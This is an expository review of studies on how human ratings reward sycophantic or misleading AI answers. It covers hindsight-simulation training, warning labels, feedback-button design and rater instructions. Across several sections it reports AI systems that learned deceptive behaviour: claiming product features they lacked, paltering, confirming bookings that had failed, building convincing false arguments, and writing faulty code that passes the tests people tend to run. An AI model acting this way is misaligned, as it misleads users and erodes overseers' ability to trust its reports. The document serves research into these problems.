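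People can also follow an assistant they consider unreliable. Among users of Carro's agreeing version who never learned the correct answers, 16 followed it on all three questions. Yet 15 of these 16 described its responses as unreliable or inaccurate, and three-quarters attributed this to its tendency to agree with them.

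## Letting people see the outcome before they rate

People usually rate an answer before they know how well it will serve them. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A chatbot that says so disappoints the customer right away, while one that falsely says two models have 8K may get five stars, because the customer isn't disappointed until the television arrives.

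*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested whether showing evaluators the outcome before they rate would remove the reward for the false answer. The customer has stated no opinion for the chatbot to agree with, so the chatbot can only report an unwelcome fact or hide it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice on the spot is partly rating a prediction. The foresight value of an answer is how well the user expects things to turn out after hearing it. The hindsight value is how well they are likely to turn out given the facts. If U(s) is the benefit to the user when the facts are s, then:

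foresight value = sum over s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is a probability from a source that the assistant's answer can't influence.

In the shop, Liang and colleagues set the benefit (they call it true utility) at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable purchase earns the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice earns 1. Suppose no television has 8K, but a false assurance leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheapest one does:

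| Answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance, customer buys | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
| Honest answer, customer buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

The false answer scores 0.8 higher than the honest one when the customer rates immediately, but the honest answer scores 1 higher when the customer rates after seeing the outcome. An assistant can raise the customer's expectations, b(s), just by talking, so training on immediate ratings rewards it for doing so whether or not the outcome improves. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

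Liang and colleagues also prove that evaluators' choices get closer to fully informed ones as they see further ahead. If each step into the future matters γ times as much as the one before, outcomes more than N steps ahead can shift a comparison by at most γ^(N+1) of the full range of possible benefit. With γ at 0.9, this limit is 90% with no hindsight and 11% with 20 steps of it. A buyer can see a television's resolution after one step, but the results of career advice may take many steps to appear.

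### Simulating the purchase

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to the results of bad advice would be unethical in many settings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated both the customer and the outcome with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The simulated customer needed a particular feature and had three products to choose from, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. After a conversation, the customer bought one product or none, then learned whether the purchase had the feature. The customer did this with two shops and then picked the one with the better service. In the comparison condition, the customer picked a shop straight after the conversations, without learning the outcome.

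The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons of this kind for shopping, 10,000 for restaurant recommendations and 10,000 for online courses. They used these comparisons to train two small chatbots, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

Training the smaller chatbot by reinforcement learning on immediate choices lowered the average true utility in the shop to −0.71, meaning that most simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Training it on choices made with hindsight brought the average to +0.18. The average was nearly as high (+0.12) when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, though less accurately. The simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't raise its score by causing them.

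### Two hundred shoppers, before and after

The researchers then had 200 people use the larger chatbot in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version trained on immediate choices, and half used a version trained with hindsight. Each participant needed a product with a particular feature, could ask about that feature or the price, and read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

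| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to +0.33. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random user's rating of the misleading chatbot would be higher than a random user's rating of the hindsight-trained one about 51% of the time. After users had seen the outcome, the hindsight-trained chatbot would be rated higher about 71% of the time.

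This is weak evidence that the shoppers penalised bad news, since the more honest chatbot lost almost nothing on the first rating. Their main difficulty seems to have been telling true good news from false. But the scenarios were a random sample, and the shop probably stocked a suitable product in some of them. An experiment using only cases where the shop had no suitable product would give a better estimate of the penalty.

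Immediate satisfaction was correlated with true utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not among users of the other chatbot. Immediate ratings can therefore be informative when an assistant is already fairly honest, but they are much less useful for detecting one that isn't.

Nearly all the change between the two ratings came from the misleading chatbot, whose rating fell by more than a point after shoppers learned the outcome. The rating of the chatbot that truthfully gave bad news stayed almost the same. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so someone who had been told that no television had 8K never found out how a false answer would have harmed them.

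When an evaluator compares two answers, the honest one wins if seeing the outcome lowers the other's rating far enough. That may not be enough for thumbs ratings, which users usually give to a single answer. A shop that trained its chatbot on product returns would have a similar problem, because returns provide no feedback on answers that led customers not to buy.

### What the chatbots learned to say

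Much the same team later examined what training on immediate satisfaction had done to the chatbots' claims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, varied what the larger chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded whether it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
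| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The listing didn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the product lacked the feature, the chatbot said so 61.9% of the time before training and 25.8% afterwards. When the listing didn't specify whether the product had the feature, the chatbot admitted it didn't know 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. Over 80% of the trained chatbot's replies got the top satisfaction rating.

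The researchers also used a multiple-choice question to estimate the probability the chatbot assigned to each claim. After training, its claims followed those probabilities much less closely, so it had not simply become confused about the products. Similarly, a booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learned to confirm trips it had failed to book.

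Liang and colleagues also looked at paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as describing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with a drop in the customer's true utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, which made it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they measured. Asking raters to check facts would not fully solve the problem, because they would find nothing false.

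Hindsight can also leave room for paltering. In one example from *RLHS*, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable, so the simulated outcome gave no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81 (770/950) by the researchers' formula, but the evaluator couldn't know that the $770 dishwasher would have scored 1.

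The researchers also tried showing the evaluator the full information, a version they call oracle hindsight. This brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but real customers rarely learn so much about the products they didn't buy.

### A small effect on sycophancy

Liang and colleagues tested whether what the models learned carried over to other subjects. One test measured how much a model's answers shifted when the user stated different preferences (lower is better). The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate choices 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight 0.667. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and the researchers give no margin of error.

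The effect on made-up facts was larger. Average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate choices and 50% after training with hindsight. That is plausible, because in training the chatbot could gain by inventing a product feature but had few chances to defer to a customer's opinion. Hindsight training in a shop may make an assistant less likely to make things up but no more willing to contradict people. To find out whether hindsight can reduce sycophancy more, researchers would need to train on conversations in which users state false beliefs and later discover their mistake.

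### How far the result reaches

A simulated customer, rather than people, supplied the training feedback in *RLHS*. The researchers checked it against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people choosing between the two shops in each. The majority agreed with the simulated customer every time, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but that would still happen about 11% of the time if the true rate of matching the majority were only 80%, and majority votes don't show how many people disagreed. *Machine Bullshit* used the same trained chatbots, so it doesn't independently replicate the result.

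The bigger limitation is that hindsight works unusually well in a shop, where the outcome arrives quickly, anyone can check it, and it depends almost entirely on whether the chatbot told the truth. Many outcomes in ordinary life are less informative. Someone who takes antibiotics for flu will probably feel better within a week or two, as they would have without them. If they give their rating then, an assistant that agreed the antibiotics would help may look right. A writer whose story is rejected by a magazine may conclude that the assistant's praise was wrong, even though magazines reject good stories too.

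Luck can also make ratings given after the outcome less fair. John and colleagues found that people disliked a research assistant who merely read out a losing number. A user who follows sensible advice and is unlucky might blame the adviser in the same way. Collecting the rating before the outcome would at least avoid this.

A simulation can avoid some of these problems by showing what would have happened under each answer, but only if its predictions are accurate. If the simulating model wrongly treated antibiotics as a cure for flu, it would show a quick recovery and make the false answer look correct. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant would have no incentive to create that error, but training would still reward it for repeating the error.

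Moral criticism is harder still. The user who read a partner's private messages may regret it if the partner finds out and leaves, but may not if the partner never finds out, and neither outcome settles whether reading them was wrong. A model simulating the outcome would have to predict the partner's reaction, and the model's moral leanings would probably influence that prediction. Showing the user the partner's side of the story before asking for a rating might be a closer equivalent of hindsight, but nobody in these studies tried it.

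Users have even less to look back on when the subject is a political belief. The effects of rent control, for example, take years to appear and are hard to separate from everything else that happens in a city. A user who received flattering agreement about it has no clear outcome, such as a returned purchase, by which to judge the response.

The formal argument also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. But an assistant that persuades someone to see the world differently can influence the later rating as well as the first. In Sharma and colleagues' study of rated Claude conversations, some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and then acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of them still expressed belief in the theory even after losing money or damaging relationships. By contrast, users who had sent messages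 drafted by Claude often regretted it.

Both groups had seen consequences, but only the second treated them as evidence against the advice. Delaying ratings until the outcome is known is therefore least likely to work for the users whose false beliefs the assistant has reinforced most. The researchers could see only what users reported within a single conversation, so some users may have changed their minds later.

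### Asking real users days or weeks later

A company could skip the simulation and ask people again later. An earlier version of *RLHS* emphasised the benefits of delaying human feedback, and OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people don't necessarily find out how advice turned out just because time has passed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people still preferred the sycophantic assistant after three weeks, when many of them may have had no clear evidence about whether its advice was good.

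*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows that delayed ratings are practical but can be uninformative. In the study, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, though paid participants are easier to bring back than ordinary users.

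At that point, three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the advice. The researchers asked whether the advice had made them feel better, and people who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But the difference was just as large in the control group, whose overall ratings were indistinguishable from the treatment group's. The high ratings may therefore reflect the kind of person who follows advice, or a wish to justify having followed it, more than the quality of GPT-4o's advice.

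In the same experiment, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being straight after the conversation than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. If discomfort lowers ratings and then fades, immediate ratings of difficult conversations will be too low, which is one reason to wait. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured people's mood and health rather than how they rated the assistant.

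Pleasant effects can also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user to one that avoided it. The first made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and did not lead to better psychological or social health. These results concern warmth and attachment, and an assistant can be warm without agreeing with everything.

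*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that challenges users' beliefs about what happened in their breakup, which comes closer to unwelcome criticism. Some participants found its directness uncomfortable, and others valued it. After seven days, participants who had used it once were less distressed than a control group that had only filled in questionnaires, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Ratings collected only at the end of the session would have captured the discomfort but not this later difference in distress.

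The trial had no group that used a reassuring chatbot, so it doesn't show that the challenges themselves helped. Lower distress also doesn't prove that the chatbot was right about the relationship, since a comforting falsehood might have reduced distress just as much. For personal questions like this one, a later rating can show whether people feel better, but not whether the assistant told them the truth, which the television's specifications did show in the shop.

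## Warning labels and the design of feedback controls

A later rating helps only if it becomes clear whether the advice was good, which may never happen after a quarrel with a friend. A company can also change what people see while they use and rate an assistant. It can warn them that the assistant tends to agree with them, replace the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with another control, or ask a more precise question. A large experiment has tested warnings, but there is much less evidence about the other two changes.

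### Four versions of one chat window

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic assistant. The assistant followed the design of the affirming one in the *Science* experiment on conflicts, and conversations again lasted eight turns. The four randomly assigned groups differed only in the banner above the chat:

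- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated that warning and mentioned "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

Participants then rated the assistant and answered questions about the conflict. The table shows how each banner changed the answers, in standard deviations, compared with no banner. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the differences in the last two rows was significant either.

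| Measure | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant's moral character | – | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | – | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | – | – | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | – | – | – |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
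| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure, although Ibrahim and colleagues point out that recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of disclosure. The two warnings lowered most ratings slightly. If quality ratings followed a normal curve, there would be about a 46% chance that a random user who saw the impact banner would rate quality higher than a random user who saw no banner.

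Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic assistant but don't reliably reduce its influence. The second conclusion is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting. The 95% confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 (sycophancy banner) or 0.20 (impact banner) in people's belief that they had been right, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The evidence against the impact banner is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the largest plausible improvement is 0.09.

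The estimated falls in perceived objectivity (0.11) and in people's belief that they were right (0.08 and 0.09) are nearly the same size, but only the fall in perceived objectivity is statistically significant. The apparent gap between perception and influence may therefore be partly due to where the significance threshold lies. But any protection the warnings gave was small.

The banners were likely to offer little protection because they warned people that the assistant might agree with them when they were wrong, but gave no information about whether they were wrong about this conflict. Someone who disregards the assistant's approval still has their own opinion, which may already have been that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other explanations: flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners didn't change, and people may assume that a general warning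 applies to others.

### What lower ratings would do to training

A developer who trains on user ratings might welcome lower scores for flattery. In the *Science* experiment, the affirming assistant scored about 0.35 standard deviations higher on quality than the disapproving one. A banner that lowered the affirming assistant's score by 0.14 standard deviations, without changing the other's, would close about two-fifths of that gap.

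But the banner experiment had no assistant that objected, so it can't show whether the lead would shrink. A user warned that the assistant tends to agree might take an objection more seriously because it is unusual. Or the warning might make users trust everything the assistant writes a little less, corrections as much as flattery. Testing this would require an assistant that tends to agree and one that objects, each with and without the banner.

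In a preference comparison, both answers appear under the same banner, so a general loss of trust would leave the Bradley–Terry score gap unchanged.

Some of the fall in ratings may also come from the questionnaire. Participants rated the chatbot's objectivity after eight turns under a banner about undeserved agreement, and some may have repeated the banner's message. That effect might not carry over to ordinary users, who could soon stop noticing a permanent banner. There is also a risk that a company would see lower ratings for flattery and conclude that its users were safer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer "a false sense of protection" for this reason.

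### Warnings in political conversations

In psychology, "inoculation" means warning people about a form of manipulation before they encounter it. Marvel and Ju (2026) tried this in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

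Warnings had a much larger effect in two experiments on AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The model argued against each person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding to the warning which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

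The two sets of results may be less contradictory than they look, because warnings could have the same effect on trust in both settings and still protect people in only one. Someone who discounts an argument against their opinion keeps that opinion, as does someone who discounts flattery. Keeping it counts as successful resistance in a persuasion experiment but as a failure in a sycophancy experiment.

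Corrections are also attempts to change someone's mind, so a warning that makes one-sided political arguments less persuasive might do the same to an accurate explanation that antibiotics don't act on viruses. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. They found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI, but they didn't report how people rated the conversations.

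Awareness of sycophancy helped more in a theoretical model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from what a chatbot tells them. Users who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, without knowing how sycophantic it was, could quickly detect one that agreed too much, and they became trapped in false beliefs much less often than users who suspected nothing. A sycophantic chatbot still generally put them at greater risk than one that made things up without trying to please them. The simulated users gave each reply exactly the weight it deserved, whereas the people who saw the banners in the experiment on personal conflicts seem to have trusted the assistant a little less without reconsidering the quarrel much.

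### What people mean by a thumb

Live user signals usually come from simple controls, which a company can redesign more easily than it can change how people reason. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study these controls. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 32 let users give feedback on those features. The companies almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. A user may therefore get a form to explain why a correction annoyed them, but not one to explain why they were grateful for it.

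The researchers then built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it to report imagined problems. All of them noticed the thumbs when these were below the AI's output. Participants readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. For harmful content or a technical fault, some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead, and some thought the thumbs were only for voting. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating the latest output or the whole feature.

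A thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore seems to measure roughly whether the AI helped, rather than whether it was right. A shopper who learns that none of the laptops on a shortlist fits the budget might press thumbs-down because the search failed, without resenting or doubting the answer. In the data, that rating would look the same as one given out of dislike for bad news.

Participants mostly preferred thumbs to the three alternatives Frik and colleagues tried. A text link was easier to miss and didn't allow a quick vote. A five-star scale left people unsure what they were rating and required finer distinctions than they wanted to make. Some people couldn't tell how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. These reasons all concern convenience. The researchers didn't test which control best separates good answers from bad ones, and a star rating would at least record how strongly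 people felt.

Frik and colleagues warn that labels such as "Like" and "Helpful" could lead users to think about appearance or personal benefit and overlook other qualities. They suggest neutral wording, such as "Give positive feedback", for the text shown when a user points at a thumb icon. The advice is sensible, but they didn't compare ratings collected under different labels.

Few of the existing products explained what would happen to the feedback, such as whether it would train the model for everyone or only adjust that user's recommendations. This could also affect how people rate corrections, because someone who thinks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only adjusts their own chatbot has good reason to rate answers by how much they like them.

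### Asking for reasons

After a user gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, the prototype offered a comment box and, for negative feedback, eight preset reasons. Most participants liked the presets, and several thought the company was more likely to act on feedback that combined a preset with a comment. Frik and colleagues recommend offering six to eight presets, letting users choose more than one, and putting "Other" last.

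Asking users to give a reason for a thumbs-down could help a developer tell whether an answer was bad or just unwelcome. If someone marks the flu answer "inaccurate", the developer can check a medical reference, find that it was right and discard the vote. But the presets described in the study don't include one for an answer that was right but unwelcome. The nearest is "Not what I was looking for", which several participants found vague and thought added little to a thumbs-down. Some of the eBay staff who assessed existing products had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". An option such as "Correct, but not what I hoped for" would be more useful here, if people were willing to choose it.

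Frik and colleagues advise making these details optional, because people who think they must explain themselves may leave without voting. Many thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes will then still lack a reason, and the people who give reasons may differ from the other voters, much as people who vote differ from those who don't.

The prototype also let users withdraw feedback within six seconds of sending it. One participant could imagine wanting this after sending something "in the heat of the moment". Six seconds may not be long enough for a writer to calm down after reading that the ending of their short story doesn't work.

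### Asking whether the answer was correct

A more direct approach is to ask two questions, "Was this correct?" and "Did you like it?" No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether people rate the same correction differently depending on which question they are asked. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, truthfulness was the quality people mentioned most often when describing in general terms what they wanted from AI. But Naveed and Fain's own experiment with an accuracy-first assistant had no separate question about accuracy.

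The closest test concerns an AI admitting that it doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw 18 general questions with an AI's responses. Some responses were true, some were false, and for most groups a few were refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question." People rated their satisfaction with every response on a five-point scale and separately rated the accuracy of the true and false answers.

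On average, people rated true answers 0.82 points higher than false ones for accuracy and 0.75 points higher for satisfaction, so the accuracy question separated the two only slightly better than the satisfaction question. But the published estimates show that people were about 1.6 points more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, so a developer who trained on satisfaction alone would teach the assistant to guess rather than refuse.

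Explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Refusing some questions also didn't lead people to consider the assistant's other answers more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused.

The questions had known answers, so these low scores are not purely a penalty for candour. Nahar and colleagues also didn't ask about the accuracy of refusals, and none of the responses contradicted anything the participant had said.

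*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) comes closer to measuring how people rate criticism of their own work. Physics students received AI feedback on their solutions and rated its correctness and usefulness separately. They gave it an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and 3.6 for usefulness, so they distinguished between the two. But their judgements of correctness were not very reliable. On one problem, they rated correct feedback 4.3 for correctness on average and incorrect feedback 4.0, but the difference was not significant. Only nine of the 36 ratings were for incorrect feedback, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

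A question about correctness records what the user believes, so its value depends on the kind of bad news. The laptop shopper can accept that no product fits and still be disappointed, and two questions would let them report both. The person who thinks antibiotics cure flu may sincerely answer that the correction was wrong. Asking that person only about correctness could even increase the penalty, because if they liked the assistant's friendly manner, they could no longer give it credit for that.

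## Choosing, instructing and assisting raters

Developers have more control over paid raters than over users who click thumbs up or down. They can choose the raters, tell them what to value, and give them time and tools to check answers. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly on tasks where no user had stated a mistaken belief, so applying the results to the bad-news penalty involves some guesswork.

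### Separating the author from the judge

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that assistants become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts (author-coupled rating) than when independent people rate them, because raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs (self-agreement). For example, someone who asks for antibiotics to treat flu usually believes that antibiotics work against flu, which one of the answers corrects. An independent rater is only as likely to believe this as anyone else.

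Suppose, as an invented example, that people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer over a correction 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 40% of the time. If authors always believe what they write, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons under author-coupled rating, a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.85. If 30% of independent raters share the belief, the agreeing answer wins 49% of the time (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%) and the gap almost disappears. If 80% share it, the agreeing answer still wins 64% of the time, so independent rating helps least with the most widespread misconceptions.

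It may also do little about raters who know the belief is false but choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or saves the user embarrassment. Shapira and colleagues also mention this motive, which doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt.

The conjecture is plausible, but their experiments measured existing preference models and didn't compare the two ways of collecting ratings. The public datasets can't settle it either. The preference for agreement was weakest in Community Alignment, where raters wrote only some of the prompts, but its answers and raters' tasks also differed from those in the other datasets.

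Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write questions about things they believe, then showing the same pairs of answers to the writers and to strangers whose beliefs had been recorded. If writers and like-minded strangers made the same choices, a preference for answers that match one's own beliefs would be enough to explain the bias. If writers rejected corrections more often than strangers who shared their mistake, hurt pride would be a more likely cause, and having different people write the questions and rate the answers would help even with common misconceptions.

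### What raters are asked to value

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness in the final evaluations, but not when they were producing the training data. The raters judged different answers at each stage, so comparing the two stages can't isolate how much this instruction affected their choices.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* prints the instructions for two groups of raters, and neither set ranks truthfulness above or below helpfulness. One group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be as the user. The other group first checked each answer for ten kinds of error. One kind was being factually wrong "regardless of what the request said", and the instructions told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

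Refusing a reasonable request lowered the first group's scores more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered them much less. The second group's overall scores followed the errors more closely, so a checklist may make raters give errors more weight. But some of the difference is to be expected, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores.

Asking raters about accuracy separately may not stop annoyance from affecting their accuracy ratings. The researchers mixed in some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these as less factual, although being off topic should not have made them more likely to contain false statements. Someone irritated by a correction might likewise mark it as inaccurate, but the experiment didn't test this.

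*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a developer can change how people state preferences. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle gains 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal, and loses a point for each move. They then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to get them to choose either the path that had earned more points so far or the one that left the vehicle able to reach the higher final score.

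The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, without the change and then with it.

| Change | Points so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying a figure for each path that reflects the rule | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to apply the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training them in one game, then testing them in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
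| Rewording the question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figures had a large effect, even though nobody told participants to use them. Training also worked, but training in the second, more complicated rule didn't carry over to a new game. Participants in that condition found it harder to concentrate, so fatigue may have been the reason.

Rewording the question was the easiest change to make but the least reliable. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" increased matches with the first rule by about ten percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no effect on matches with the second rule, which people already followed about 70% of the time. In a version of the game that involved chance, one reworded question moved choices significantly towards a rule the researchers hadn't intended.

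People trained in the first rule only partly agreed with it (4.2 on a seven-point scale), yet three-quarters of their choices followed it. This suggests that people can apply a standard they don't fully share, which is encouraging for a developer who wants raters to put truth above pleasantness. But apart from the experiment with displayed figures, each condition had only nine or ten participants, and the statistical tests treated every choice as independent. The choices also concerned a vehicle's path, so nobody had to choose an answer that said they were wrong.

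Raters may also choose differently if they know what their choices are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people often adjusted their judgements when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Raters who know they are training an assistant might tolerate an unwelcome correction for the sake of later users, and they might also teach the assistant to be gentle.

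### Errors that raters miss

Even raters who want to reward the truth have to recognise it. In a further experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without telling the raters. Crowdworkers marked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves:

| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
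|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their figures are rough. Still, the gap between their judgements and the crowdworkers' is large, and it grew steadily as the answers became more confident.

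Answers rated as more assertive also received higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assured. This means raters are more likely to suspect an error in a hesitant correction, such as "I'm not sure antibiotics would help", than in a brisk endorsement of antibiotics.

Training on human approval can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge whether the model was right. The evaluators had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

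The researchers ran the training twice, each time with a preference model built from a different source of human judgement. Neither run made the model noticeably more accurate, but both made its mistakes more convincing. When the preference model was trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. When it was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, they accepted 70.2%, up from 46.7%. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

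In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program worked, and they could run it and write tests for it. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, people approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more likely to work. The model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the kind of tests people tended to run.

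These results show the limits of telling raters to put truth first. The evaluators had a financial reason to find the truth and still accepted more falsehoods after training. The results don't measure a bad-news penalty, since no user had stated a belief. The models are also far behind current ones, so the results don't show how often today's assistants mislead evaluators.

### Fact-checking with help from AI

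One response is to help raters check facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Without human help, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote.

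The fact-checker was much less accurate (60.5%) on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. Raters did better on these, so the researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output to see which would help them further. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help significantly improved overall accuracy.

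Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning reached about 85% accuracy when the verdict was right, but did worse than raters with no help when it was wrong. Raters who saw only evidence did better than unassisted raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Another group saw an AI argument for each verdict, which made no significant difference in either case.

In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate. Experience may therefore help raters more than a tool does, although some of the improvement could be due to weaker raters dropping out.

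Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people otherwise. It was 91.3% when those people could see the evidence. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the researchers collected the assisted ratings later. When practised raters had no help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

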